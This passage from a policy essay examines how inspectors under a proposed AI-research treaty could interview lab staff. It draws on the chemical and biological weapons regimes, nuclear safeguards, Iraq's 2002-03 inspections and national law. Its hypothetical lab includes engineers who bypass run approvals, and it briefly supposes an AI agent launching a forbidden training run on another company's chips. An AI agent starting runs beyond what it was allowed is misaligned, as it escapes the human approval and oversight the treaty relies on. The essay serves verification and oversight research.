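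Scher expects signed statements to be cheap but ineffective against a highly competent adversary. Five people who know nothing can sign in good faith, so the signatories would need access to the projects they vouched for, including those inside a tent. Harack and colleagues discuss a related idea for whistleblower programmes, in which a designated group is guaranteed certain information. They accept that a state could hide activity from the group, but think inspectors might overcome this by verifying the lab's digital systems, which could show who saw what and when.

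A named person can also know little about the runs she approves. If she approves proposals without reading them, her signature mainly establishes whom to blame. The treaty could limit how many runs one person may approve in a day, or require a second person from another team to read each proposal. Either rule would slow the lab down, which some of the treaty's supporters would welcome. The second would also add a witness who does not report to the same manager.

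None of this ensures that the responsible person will talk. Scher suggests that national leaders publicly declare that taking part in a secret project is a serious offence, even on a superior's orders. James Schlesinger set a precedent in 1973 when, as director of the CIA, he ordered all its employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. Such a declaration might persuade a junior engineer whose manager was breaking the rules without the government's knowledge. It would be less persuasive if the government had ordered the project, since a leader could make the same declaration while funding the project.

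Rules about named people also apply only to projects that inspectors know about. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem in verifying limits on research. He places interviews fourth among eight methods for dealing with covert projects, behind whistleblowers and two kinds of intelligence gathering. For labs that have declared themselves, Scher expects automated checks, such as AI review of code and monitoring of what models are doing, to work best. At the invented lab, an automated review might well find the script before any inspector asked about it, if the engineers had stored it where the review would look.

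## The right to interview in weapons treaties

If inspectors at the hypothetical lab want to ask the manager about the forty runs she approved, the treaty's wording determines whether they can see her alone, whether an official can block a question, and what happens if she does not answer. Some weapons agreements give inspectors no explicit right to interview anyone, while a Security Council resolution on Iraq let them take witnesses and their families abroad for interviews.

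### Chemical weapons inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention is probably the most useful model, because it has applied to private companies as well as governments since 1997. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit chemical plants to check what states have declared. Under Part II, paragraph 46 of the convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, they may interview "any facility personnel in the presence of representatives of the inspected State Party" to establish relevant facts. They may ask only for information that the inspection needs.

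The state may object that a question is irrelevant. If the head of the inspection team insists, the team gives the state the question in writing, and the state replies. The team may note any refusal and any explanation for it in the part of its report that covers the state's cooperation.

At the invented lab, an inspector might ask the manager which of the forty proposals she opened before approving them. An official could object that the treaty requires her to approve runs and does not mention reading the proposals. If the team leader disagrees, the question goes to a ministry, which may reply in careful official language, and paragraph 46 sets no deadline for the reply. The inspectors never hear the manager's own answer and can't ask her a follow-up question.

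Inspectors have a stronger right to see records than to interview people. Paragraph 47 lets them inspect any documents they consider relevant and has no procedure for objections. An inspector who expects an objection to a question may therefore do better to ask for the relevant document first.

Other provisions in Part II affect interviews. The inspected state provides or arranges interpreters, so a Chinese engineer might answer an American inspector through someone the Chinese government had chosen. A state can also reject individual inspectors in advance, but once it has notice of an inspection, it can't remove anyone from that team. Under an AI treaty, a state could use such a rule to keep out the few inspectors with enough experience of frontier research to notice an evasive technical answer. The annex's section on immunities gives inspectors diplomatic immunities but does not cover the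 people they question.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has different interview rules for investigations into the possible use of chemical weapons. Paragraph 21 of Part XI gives inspectors the right to interview people who may have been affected, eyewitnesses, medical staff, and others who treated or came into contact with the victims. The paragraph does not require a state representative to be present and has no procedure for objecting to questions. The interviews still may not be private, because the general rules let a state ask for its representatives to accompany inspectors. But the right covers people outside any facility, many of whom have no employer to protect.

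The United Nations has its own, more cautious procedure for investigating alleged weapons use. *Interviewing of witnesses/victims*, guidance from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), tells investigators to consider the receiving state's involvement and consent when they plan interviews. It also tells them to adapt their questionnaires to the case and their technique to the local culture.

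An AI treaty could make a similar distinction. In routine inspections, the right might cover only the lab's staff. After a serious incident, such as an agent starting a forbidden run on another company's chips, the right might extend to that company's engineers and anyone else who saw what happened.

### What happens in a routine inspection

*Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the UK government's guide for businesses that expect a visit, shows that most of this questioning is routine. The guide has no section on interviews. It advises companies to have knowledgeable people available, such as plant and laboratory managers. Inspectors will ask them about their work while walking round the site. If a manager is free only on certain days, the inspectors can rearrange their plan.

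An OPCW team usually has two to four inspectors. Three British officials normally escort it throughout, two from the responsible ministry and a technical adviser from the defence laboratory at Porton Down. The company adds its own escorts, so an employee answering a question may have more people listening from her own side than from the OPCW. The officials are there to help the inspectors get what they need, but also to protect confidential information and keep the inspectors within their mandate.

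Advance notice gives the company time to prepare. Inspectors give at least 48 hours' notice before arriving at a plant that handles chemicals in the convention's second category of risk, and they can stay for up to 96 hours. For lower-risk plants, they give at least 120 hours' notice and can stay for up to 24 hours. Either stay can be extended if all sides agree. Two days would be enough time for four engineers at the invented lab to agree on a story about their script.

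The OPCW's report template has a table for recording each interviewee's name, the interviewers, the time, the type of recording and the level of confidentiality. Government officials and company staff review the draft report and can suggest changes before the team leader signs it. The review catches mistakes and protects trade secrets, but it may also let an employer see what its staff told the inspectors.

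The people questioned mainly help inspectors understand records. At plants that handle the listed chemicals, inspectors do a "mass balance", checking that the quantities made, bought and imported match those used, sold, exported, lost or thrown away. If they can't do this because records are missing, or if they don't get enough access to buildings, they may record an "uncertainty". An uncertainty is very rare and suggests to every other member of the convention that the state may be breaking it. The guide does not list a refused interview as a cause of an uncertainty.

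This system seems to work well for checking quantities. Britain has about ten inspections a year, and most end without incident. Inspectors could check an AI lab's declared runs against its chip logs in a similar way. But the forty runs would match the logs whether or not the manager had read the proposals, so an inspector trying to establish that would depend much more on the interview than an OPCW inspector normally does.

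The convention also lets one state demand a challenge inspection of any site in another, declared or not, with only 12 hours' notice. According to the UK guide, no state has ever requested one. The OPCW has therefore questioned company staff mostly during visits where both sides expected the declaration to be broadly correct. Inspectors looking for a hidden AI project could not expect the same cooperation.

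### The biological weapons protocol

States came close to agreeing on an interview clause for biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, completed in 1972, has no verification measures. From 1995 an Ad Hoc Group of its members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits and investigations. Government experts had already listed interviewing among the possible on-site measures.

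By August 2000, the BWC Ad Hoc Group had a draft under which investigators could interview relevant staff at a suspect facility. It resembled paragraph 46 but was weaker in several ways:

- Each interviewee had to give explicit consent.
- The state's representatives in the room could include a legal adviser or a senior member of the facility's own staff.
- The state could object to a question because it touched on national security or commercial secrets, as well as because it was irrelevant.
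- An investigator who insisted on a question had to explain its relevance in writing.
- The team had to give advance notice of interview requests. It also had to show the state its initial plan, including which personnel it wanted to reach, before the investigation began.

Under these rules, the lab's head of research could sit beside the manager while she explained the forty approvals. An official could declare almost any question about research agents commercially sensitive. The investigators could note a refusal in their report, as under the chemical convention, but commercial sensitivity would now be an acceptable reason for it.

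Unless the state agreed otherwise, an investigation could also last no more than 84 consecutive hours, and the team could split into no more than two groups. If each group did five interviews a day, the team could complete only about 35, even if it did nothing else. If five of the invented lab's 500 researchers knew about a violation and the team chose interviewees at random, it would have about a 30% chance of interviewing at least one of the five, so it would need good leads before it arrived.

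The interview paragraphs contain no square brackets, which marked disputed wording elsewhere in the draft. So all the negotiators could apparently accept the weak wording while they were still arguing about the larger question of access.

The group's chairman, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, proposed a 210-page compromise in March 2001 to break the deadlock. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The Composite Protocol Text*, compared it with the latest negotiated draft. They found that its article on investigations was largely based on the draft's language, so the rules on interviews probably changed little. Investigators and the state would negotiate how much access to allow, and the state would make the final decision. Pearson, Dando and Sims thought this was a reasonable balance.

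Brugger's *Executive Summary of the Chairman's Text* describes other protections for the inspected state. Teams on routine visits could normally bring voice recorders, but the host could decide whether the recorders were used, and it would receive copies of all the information the team obtained. The host of an investigation could also receive copies. An employee who was recorded therefore could not count on keeping what she said from her own government.

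### Why the talks failed

The main disputes were about access to facilities in general, and interviews were a small part of that. The Arms Control Association's *Tóth Issues Draft BWC Protocol, Reactions in Geneva Mixed* reports that some states wanted investigations to go ahead unless the new organisation's Executive Council voted to stop them. Others feared that states would abuse this and wanted the council to approve each investigation. Tóth's compromise required a majority vote in favour before investigators could enter a suspect facility.

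Some developing countries also wanted the protocol to bring national export controls under common rules, but the compromise did not do this. The American drug industry was worried about trade secrets and opposed routine visits. According to Brugger, Tóth exempted some production plants, such as drug companies' antibiotic plants, from randomly chosen visits at least until the protocol's first review.

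At first the compromise seemed to have a chance. *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining* (Rissanen 2001) reports that the group's spring session ended with applause. But that summer the United States rejected the text. Its ambassador, Donald Mahley, said one overarching concern was the inherent difficulty of designing a mechanism suited to biological weapons (quoted in Dando and Whitby 2025). He also argued that the protocol would do little to detect or deter cheating, while putting national security and business secrets at risk. By August, the group was struggling to agree even on a report of its own work, according to *Uncertain Future as AHG Drafts Report* (Rissanen 2001).

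Other states were also obstacles to the protocol. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research organisation, notes that China, Cuba, Iran and several others had earlier resisted replacing the negotiated draft with the chairman's text. Cuba still complained that Washington had demanded weaker clauses and then rejected the protocol partly because it was weak.

This complaint should worry anyone drafting an AI treaty. Negotiators might give up private interviews to satisfy a reluctant government, which might then conclude that the remaining inspections are too weak to justify the intrusion. A government could also easily adapt Mahley's objection to AI, because chips and research agents can do both permitted and forbidden work, just as the same laboratory equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon.

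Members of the convention have since returned to the subject in the BWC Working Group, whose *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) lists seven sessions on strengthening the convention between March 2023 and December 2025. The group held its ninth session in August 2026, according to the United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*. The convention still has no inspectors and no right to interview anyone, a quarter of a century after Tóth's draft.

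### Nuclear safeguards and Resolution 1441

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. Most states without nuclear weapons have a comprehensive safeguards agreement based on a model from the early 1970s. The agreement lets inspectors examine records, measure nuclear material, check instruments, and use cameras and seals, but gives them no express right to interview staff. The state may send representatives to accompany the inspectors, provided they do not hinder the inspectors' work.

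The Model Additional Protocol of 1997, written after inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme, gives them much more access to information and places. A state that accepts it must describe its research on the nuclear fuel cycle, even if the research uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more sites, take environmental samples and ask the state to clarify its declarations. But they still have no express right to choose a scientist and question her in private.

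The IAEA's founding statute grants inspectors access to any person whose job involves safeguarded material or equipment. But neither model agreement sets out an interview procedure with rules about who attends or what happens after a refusal. Inspectors routinely talk to plant staff, but a formal interview with a particular scientist has usually depended on the state's cooperation.

UN Security Council Resolution 1441, adopted in November 2002, has the strongest wording on interviews. Paragraph 5 gave inspectors from the IAEA and UNMOVIC, the UN body looking for Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and missiles, "immediate, unimpeded, unrestricted, and private access" to any official or other person they wished to interview. The inspectors could choose the form and place of the interview, inside or outside Iraq, and help witnesses and their families travel abroad. They alone could decide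 whether to exclude Iraqi government observers.

Paragraph 7 of the resolution entitled the inspectors to the names of everyone who worked, or had worked, on Iraq's weapons programmes. Under paragraph 4, false statements or omissions in Iraq's declaration, together with a failure to cooperate, would be a further "material breach" of its obligations. The inspectors still had trouble getting private interviews.

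The Security Council imposed these terms on Iraq, which had lost one war and faced the threat of another. It could not impose such terms on the United States or China, where most leading AI labs are, because each can veto its resolutions. Both governments would have to accept an AI treaty's interview clause voluntarily, knowing that it would apply to their own labs.

### Choices for an AI clause

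The table sets out the wording that negotiators could borrow.

| Agreement | Whom inspectors may question | Who attends | Grounds for objecting to a question | Result of a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, general rules | Any facility personnel | State representatives | Irrelevance | Written question to the state; possible note in the report |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, alleged use | Victims, eyewitnesses, medical staff and other contacts | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule |
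| BWC Ad Hoc Group draft, 2000 | Relevant facility personnel who consent | State representatives, possibly with a lawyer or senior staff | Irrelevance, national security, commercial secrets | Written question with reasons; possible note in the report |
| IAEA model agreements | No express right | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Resolution 1441 | Any official or other person | Inspectors decide | None | Possible material breach |

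**Who may be called.** "Any facility personnel" would cover the invented lab's electricians, security guards and executives as well as its researchers. A state could comply easily, since the lab can tell its employees when to attend. But the phrase would not cover a contractor who built the second cluster or an engineer who resigned last month. Resolution 1441's wording covers both, though the government would then have to produce people over whom the lab has no authority.

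Scher and colleagues expect governments searching for hidden chips to interview technicians who know how to build data centres, and inspectors would have good reason to question the same people. A reasonable compromise would let inspectors interview current staff, contractors and anyone who left within the past few years. The declaration would name them, and inspectors would choose from the list. Requiring an interviewee's consent, as the biological draft did, protects her from compulsion but also gives her employer a chance to suggest that she refuse.

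A state representative who attends the interview can protect the witness from pressure or recruitment, and can later dispute an inaccurate account of what she said. A government worried about espionage may refuse to sign a treaty that doesn't allow this. But a witness is unlikely to implicate a ministry if someone from that ministry is sitting next to her.

Negotiators could at least exclude the employer, which the biological draft did not do, and let the witness bring a lawyer of her own choice. They could also make private interviews the default, so that nobody has to ask for one. A government that insists on attending might agree to attend only for technical subjects. An inspector could then ask the witness in private who approved a run and what she read, and ask about the algorithm later with an official present. The inspectorate should keep any recording of the private part, without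 the automatic copies that Tóth's text would have allowed.

A treaty probably has to let states refuse some questions, because an engineer's answer could give away a valuable training method. But a general exception for commercial secrets would cover most of what happens at an AI lab. It would be better to agree in advance on questions that no state may refuse, such as who approved a run, when they approved it, what they reviewed beforehand, and whether an AI agent could have started the run on its own. A witness could answer these without explaining how the model works.

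The treaty also has to settle who decides what is relevant. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Research Controls division has a representative from each member state and interprets the boundary between permitted and restricted research. It could also rule on disputed questions, if it did so within hours and no single state could block a ruling. Written answers are useful for figures that somebody has to look up. The witness should write and sign the answers herself when they concern anything she did or saw.

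**What a refusal means.** Noting a refusal in the inspection report is easy for states to accept and avoids treating a nervous employee's refusal as proof of a violation. But a government with something to hide may be willing to accept a note in order to avoid the interview. Resolution 1441 was far stricter, and few states would agree to let one failed interview count as a breach of the whole treaty.

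The draft AI treaty's rule for chips suggests a middle option. If inspectors can't get sufficient assurance that chips are not doing forbidden work, the operator must switch them off. Scher and colleagues do not extend this rule to interviews, but negotiators could. If the government refused to let the manager answer, the lab might have to pause the forty runs until inspectors had settled the matter another way, such as by checking the access history of the proposals. Unlike an unanswered question in a report, the delay would cost the lab money every day.

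Such a rule should apply only when the state or the lab blocks an interview or a question. If the manager herself chooses not to answer, she may be hiding a violation, or she may fear her employer, the inspectors or a prosecutor. Her silence would justify checking the records more closely and questioning her colleagues, but stopping the lab's work because of it would give everyone around her a reason to make her talk.

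## Domestic law on questioning private employees

A treaty can give inspectors the right to question the manager at the invented lab without giving her any duty to answer, because treaties are promises between governments. If she stays silent, any breach is her government's. A government that wants to make her speak, or to protect her when she does, has to use its own law.

The Chemical Weapons Convention makes each state responsible for any place under its jurisdiction or control, including private plants, according to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. The United States ratified the convention in April 1997 but could not carry out all of it immediately. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (1999), the authority to demand declarations from companies and access to their sites came from an act that Congress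 passed in October 1998. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that some treaties bind the country internationally but have no force in its courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out. If an AI treaty faced a similar delay, inspectors could have no legal authority over the labs for the first year or two.

### How Congress handled chemical plants

The U.S. *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* requires the government to ask a plant's owner for consent before each inspection. The owner may refuse "for any reason or no reason", and the government then needs a warrant. For a routine inspection, a judge will issue one if the site was due for inspection under the convention's selection rules. For a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant and must show probable cause.

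The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these inspections. BIS's *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities* allows inspectors to hold formal interviews with staff, and an owner who consents to an inspection also consents to the interviews. The owner's consent cannot waive the constitutional rights of the staff being interviewed.

The legal basis for interviews is weaker if the owner refuses. The Act's list of what a warrant must specify includes areas, documents, computers and samples, but not interviews. A separate section makes it unlawful to "disrupt, delay, or otherwise impede" an inspection, with civil penalties of up to $25,000 a day in the original text and up to a year in prison. It is unclear whether an employee who politely declines to talk has impeded an inspection. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court read another part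 of the same Act narrowly, so an AI law should spell out what individuals are required to do.

Other parts of the Act would fit an AI lab badly. Unless the convention requires it, an inspection may not extend to research data or personnel data. This limit protects peripheral matters at a chemical plant, but at an AI lab it would cover the main subjects of the inspectors' questions, which are the research and the people who direct it. The president may also refuse any inspection that could threaten national security, and a president could easily say this about a leading AI lab.

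Congress chose warrants after a long argument about the Fourth Amendment, which protects people and businesses from unreasonable searches. In *Harmonizing the Chemical Weapons Convention with the United States Constitution*, a study for the Defense Nuclear Agency, Stockton (1992) thought routine inspections of the most sensitive plants could proceed without warrants if Congress regulated those plants heavily enough. According to testimony published by the Cato Institute, however, the convention seemed to fail three of the five tests for an exception to the warrant requirement when applied to private industry. AI labs would have an even better case for insisting on warrants. In 2015 the Supreme Court said it had treated only four industries as closely regulated (liquor, guns, mining and car scrapyards), and the AI laws that Kwon and Casper reviewed rely mainly on what companies choose to disclose.

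Stockton warned that the United States could breach the treaty if a judge refused a warrant. The state that asked for the inspection might have good intelligence about a hidden project but be unwilling to show it to an American court.

### Self-incrimination

Under the Fifth Amendment, nobody has to give testimony that could help convict them of a crime. The privilege covers even an answer that supplies only one link in the chain of evidence. Scher and colleagues would back their research restrictions with legal prohibitions, so at the invented lab a truthful answer could amount to a confession. The four engineers who wrote the approval script could refuse to discuss it, but a colleague who had only noticed it could not, because the privilege doesn't protect people from incriminating someone else. The privilege doesn't protect companies either, so a court can make the lab hand over its approval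 records even when everyone involved stays silent.

The 1998 Act gives a cautious employee good reason to use the privilege. Congress required an FBI agent to accompany every inspection team. It also barred staff of the environmental and workplace-safety agencies from doing so, presumably to reassure companies that an inspection would not become a search for other offences. Someone interviewed on these terms at an AI lab would be speaking in front of a law enforcement officer, with no promise about how prosecutors might use the answers.

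Stockton had argued that without subpoenas the government could obtain only what people chose to give, and recommended letting the national agency responsible for the convention issue them. If a witness ignored a subpoena, the agency would go to court, and the court could punish further refusal as contempt. If the witness invoked the Fifth Amendment, the agency would ask the Attorney General for use immunity, which stops prosecutors from using a witness's answers against her but lets them prosecute on independent evidence. The witness would then have to answer. Congress left both the subpoenas and the immunity out of the Act.

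Stockton wanted the immunity to cover international offences as well, but an American official can't bind a Chinese prosecutor. In *United States v. Balsys* (1998), the Supreme Court held that fear of prosecution abroad does not entitle a witness to stay silent. It left open whether the rule might differ if governments cooperated closely enough in prosecuting the same offences. An AI treaty might meet that condition if both countries created matching crimes and shared interview records under it.

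If a government tries to avoid these problems by telling the lab to dismiss anyone who won't talk, a court could throw out the resulting statements. In *Garrity v. New Jersey* (1967), the Supreme Court threw out statements by police officers who had to choose between answering and losing their jobs. In 2019 a federal judge in New York extended this reasoning to a Deutsche Bank trader, finding that the government had in effect had the bank conduct its investigation.

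### The company's lawyer

An employee in an inspection interview has less right to a lawyer than she may expect. The Sixth Amendment right to counsel begins with a criminal prosecution, and Miranda warnings are required only when police question someone in custody. If a federal agency compels her to appear, the Administrative Procedure Act lets her bring a lawyer but doesn't require the government to pay for one. The Act doesn't clearly apply to an interview with an international inspector.

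The lawyer who sits beside an employee in an interview will often work for the lab. For most interviews this does little harm, and it may help. A good company lawyer will stop an inspector from straying into unrelated trade secrets and will tell a nervous engineer that "I don't know" is an acceptable answer. But when something has gone wrong, the lab's interests can conflict with the employee's. The lab's best defence might be that four engineers acted alone, while the engineers' might be that their manager told them to do it.

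In the United States, what an employee tells the company's lawyers in confidence can be privileged, but the privilege belongs to the company (*Upjohn Co. v. United States*, 1981). The lab could therefore withhold what she said from inspectors even if she wanted them to have it, or waive the privilege and give it to prosecutors. The American Bar Association's model rules require company lawyers to make clear whom they represent when an employee's interests differ from the company's. The rules also let them ask an employee not to volunteer information to the other side if they reasonably believe her silence won't hurt her. A lawyer could give her that advice and then sit next to her during the interview without breaking these rules.

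### Trade secrets and export rules

An employee who is willing to talk may worry about being sued. US trade-secret law, in 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official or to an attorney. It doesn't list international inspectors. The disclosure must also be solely for reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law, and a routine inspection doesn't start from any suspicion. The statute allows disclosure to an official "directly or indirectly", so the safest course today might be for the employee to tell an American official, who would then decide what to pass on to the inspectors.

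The Economic Espionage Act sets a maximum of 15 years in prison for knowingly passing on a stolen or improperly disclosed trade secret to benefit a foreign government or its agent. A prosecutor would be very unlikely to bring a case over an interview the US government had arranged. But if the United States and China ran the treaty jointly, the inspectors might be Chinese officials, so any competent lawyer would mention the statute to a client.

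The trade-secret immunity does not directly address non-disclosure agreements, which are a matter of contract. A lab that consented to the inspection would struggle to sue an employee for answering questions within the scope of that consent, but the employee would not have this defence if the inspectors entered under a warrant. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce these agreements against people who report crimes to their own government, though they have rarely considered disclosures to foreign inspectors.

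The 1998 Act protects companies much more than it protects their staff. A company can sue the United States if it loses a trade secret through an inspection. Once it shows a plausible case, the government has to disprove the claim. An inspector whose leak makes the government liable faces at least ten years of sanctions, and wrongful disclosure of confidential business information carries up to five years in prison. An AI treaty would need similar guarantees to win the labs' support, though courts would find it hard to put a price on a leaked training method. Compensating a lab would not stop it from suing an engineer who answered an inspector's questions.

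Under the Export Administration Regulations, telling a foreign national about controlled technology counts as an export, even if both people are in the United States. "Technology" here means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, so an explanation of how the lab trains its agents might qualify, but a list of names and dates rarely would. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already has a similar rule for inspections of chemical plants. An owner's consent does not cover technology on the military export list, which nobody may reveal to inspectors without government permission, and the plant must identify such technology if it can. AI labs would probably also have to identify which of their staff's knowledge is controlled before inspectors arrived, and this would give them an excuse to brief every witness.

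### China

In China, the main question is whether the government has given permission. Article 111 of the Criminal Law punishes anyone who unlawfully supplies state secrets or intelligence to an organisation or person outside the country, which would include an international inspectorate. The sentence is normally five to ten years in prison, and life in the worst cases. The Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, covers scientific and technological secrets, and an engineer may not know whether an official will later decide that her work was one. The law allows the authorities to approve disclosures to foreigners, so she needs written approval that covers her answers before she gives them.

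Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids organisations and individuals to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. The ban probably does not cover treaty inspectors, because they are not judicial or law enforcement bodies, but this is less clear for an inspector employed by the US Justice Department. The law defines data as a record of information, so Article 36 may not apply to an engineer who speaks from memory but may apply to one who reads aloud from the log of training runs. The article also requires the authorities to handle foreign requests according to China's treaties, so an AI treaty could itself be the basis for approval.

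China also restricts exports of some AI technologies. Its catalogue of restricted technologies has included personalised recommendation since 2020, and a company needs a licence to export anything the catalogue restricts. The catalogue is aimed at commerce, so it doesn't apply neatly to an interview. But China's Export Control Law of 2020 counts supplying a controlled item to a foreign organisation or individual as an export, and its controlled items include technical data. If China put the technology behind research agents under that law, a detailed answer about how an agent works could need a licence.

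A Chinese employee would also have less protection against being made to talk. The Criminal Procedure Law bars forcing anyone to prove their own guilt, yet it also requires suspects to answer investigators truthfully. If the treaty required compelled answers, Beijing could probably deliver them more easily than Washington could, though it is unclear whether those answers should be believed.

### The European Union and Britain

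European law raises fewer problems of principle. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand information from companies that make general-purpose models, but a treaty inspectorate would need its own legal basis. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a person may refuse to give regulators answers that could expose them to punitive penalties. EU data-protection law is unusual in explicitly naming international organisations. An employee who tells an inspector which colleague approved a run is passing on personal data, so the transfer would need EU authorisation or an exception for important public interests.

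Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 comes closer to compulsion. Once the government has authorised an inspection, it is an offence to refuse, without reasonable excuse, a request that a police officer or official escort makes to facilitate it. Because the request comes from a British official, the Act avoids giving a foreign inspector power over a British employee. The "reasonable excuse" exception could protect someone who fears incriminating herself, though she might have to go to court to establish how far it applies.

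### One question, two laboratories

Suppose an inspector with Chinese nationality asks an infrastructure engineer at the invented lab, in California, "Which agent started this run, and who approved it?" Under laws like today's, the engineer could decline to answer. If she did answer, the agent's name probably wouldn't be controlled technology, but it may be the codename of an unreleased model and so a trade secret. The immunity in section 1833(b) wouldn't clearly cover her, but the lab's consent to the inspection, if given, probably would.

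Her legal position on the second half of the question depends on her role. If she only maintains the scheduling software and has seen the manager's name in the approval field, she has no privilege to invoke. If she is one of the four who wrote the script, the truthful answer is "nobody", and she would be foolish to give it without immunity. The company's lawyer, who may be hearing about the script for the first time, would want to stop the interview whether or not that helped her. An inspector who is told only that she has taken legal advice and won't answer can't tell which role she had.

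An engineer at a Shanghai lab facing the same question from an American inspector would want to know whether the ministry had cleared the subject. If it had, she could read the names of the agent and the manager from the log. Otherwise, both names might be state secrets, and she would have no safe way to find out by herself. A follow-up question such as "Why could the agent start a run on its own?" would be even riskier, because she would have to explain how the system works, and neither country's export rules treat such an explanation as harmless by default.

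Inspectors could avoid some of this difficulty by asking the company for the record first. The lab has no privilege against self-incrimination, and a law could require it to log the agent and the approver for every large run. BIS already requests information in writing when another state questions American compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention. *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)* requires a person or company that receives an official request for clarification to provide the relevant information within five working days. The interview would then only have to establish whether the log was true, although that is the part most likely to incriminate someone.

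### What implementing laws would need

The most useful provision would permit employees to speak to inspectors. Each country's law should name the inspectorate and provide that an employee who answers its questions in good faith breaks no trade-secret law, export rule, secrecy law or contract. Employees could answer a short list of questions about who did what and when without further clearance, but an official would have to clear technical explanations within hours. In China, clearance for the short list should come with the treaty rather than from a ministry on the day of the interview. Employees would also need protection from retaliation.

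An employee should also have a lawyer who represents only her. The labs could pay into an independently run fund, so that no company directly chose or paid its own employees' lawyers. The company's lawyer could still raise objections about trade secrets, but from another room and through the official escort. Small firms and individual contractors would need the fund most.

Immunity should stop prosecutors from using a researcher's answers, or evidence found through them, but still allow them to prosecute her for lying or on other evidence. The other governments would have to make a matching promise in the treaty. A domestic agency should grant the immunity. The Federalist Society records an objection to a biological weapons inspection protocol under the Appointments Clause, which governs how the United States chooses officials with significant federal power. A foreign inspector with the power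 to order an American to testify would raise the same objection.

Governments could combine these protections with a power to compel answers, as Stockton wanted. The best argument for doing so is that some people want to be compelled, because an engineer with a subpoena can tell her manager that she had no choice. Compulsion would also help when the only witness to a run's approval is the person who approved it.

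Even a compelled witness can say that she doesn't remember, and inspectors could rarely prove otherwise. Court orders may take months, and the forty runs would have finished by then. Immunity can also spoil later prosecutions. In 1990 an appeals court set aside Oliver North's convictions in the Iran-Contra affair because trial witnesses might have drawn on testimony he had given Congress under immunity. Immunity might help the lab's executives most if they got it early. And if Washington demanded powers over Chinese engineers, Beijing could use those powers on them too, with fewer courts to restrain it.

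It therefore seems better to start with permission, lawyers and immunity for people who choose to talk. Compulsion, if it is used at all, should probably be limited to the few people whom the lab has named as responsible for approving runs. They could accept a duty to answer questions when they took the job, and it would cover only the approvals they signed. Even this would require Congress to depart from its approach in the 1998 Act, which forbids the government to make anyone waive a constitutional right relating to the chemical convention as a condition of a federal contract. The duty would therefore still have to come with immunity.

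## Minders, tape recorders and refusals in Iraq

When UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, they had the right to question anyone in private, and no American-style constitution or trade-secret law limited that right. Two months later, UNMOVIC had not held any private interviews, because the people it invited either declined or insisted on having a witness in the room.

### Interviews under minders

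The dispute over witnesses began with UNMOVIC's predecessor, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which worked in Iraq from 1991 to 1998. *Iraq*, a report for the US Congress (Squassoni 2003), lists the minders who sat in on interviews among the major problems of those years. Iraqi officials also bugged the inspectors' hotels and offices, so a conversation might not have been private even without a minder.

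Former IAEA officials describe similar conditions in nuclear inspections in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a recorded discussion from a US government laboratory. One of them, whom the transcript names only as Jacques, conducted dozens of interviews and recalls that officials made sure nobody abandoned the party line. He never accused anyone of lying, because "the person in front of you isn't lying, they are on duty".

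In January 2003 John Scarlett, who chaired Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, advised the prime minister's office that Iraq had used many subterfuges to interfere with UNSCOM's interviews. He added that UNSCOM had still found the interviews extremely important, particularly on biological weapons, where it had little other information. The Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war, summarises his advice.

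### Fifty-four requests

On 17 January 2003 Tony Blair told Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, that interviews without minders were important. Blix raised the matter in Baghdad a few days later, and the Iraqi government promised to "encourage" people to accept them. The promise made little difference at first. A joint UN statement of 28 January, published by the IAEA (2003), describes a man who arrived at the Al Hayat Hotel with an Iraqi official and would not speak without a witness. The next day's interview failed for the same reason. According to the statement, UNMOVIC had by then asked 16 people, although UN News' *Planned interview with Iraqi cancelled as inspections continue, UN says* gives 13.

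| Date in 2003 | People UNMOVIC had asked | Private interviews agreed or held |
|---|---|---|
| 28 January | 16 | 0 |
| 28 February | 28 | 3 |
| 7 March | 38 | 10 |
| 18 March, when inspectors left | 54 | 14 |

The second row comes from UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003), the third from Blix's speech presenting that report, and the last from Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*.

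The first three people to agree to private interviews had initially refused. They changed their minds just before Blix returned to Baghdad on 8 February, and the Iraqi government informed UNMOVIC. Seven more agreed in the week before his speech of 7 March, less than two weeks before the war began. UN News' *UN officials conduct 3 more private interviews* describes three interviews that lasted between two and a half and four hours, with no Iraqi witness present.

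Iraq said it had destroyed its forbidden weapons in 1991 but could produce few records of it, so the workers who had carried out the destruction were the main evidence. Iraq handed over many of their names only in February. Blix (2003), in *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council*, said that UNMOVIC's inspectors had interviewed no more than a handful of them before they had to leave. In Arms Control Today's *Interview with Hans Blix*, he called interviewing the workers the most interesting avenue he would have pursued, and was puzzled that Iraq could list who had transported what in 1991 but not how much.

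An AI treaty should therefore settle the interview conditions before the first inspection. Otherwise inspectors could spend their first two months at a lab arguing about who may sit in on interviews while the lab's research agents keep working.

### What the IAEA accepted

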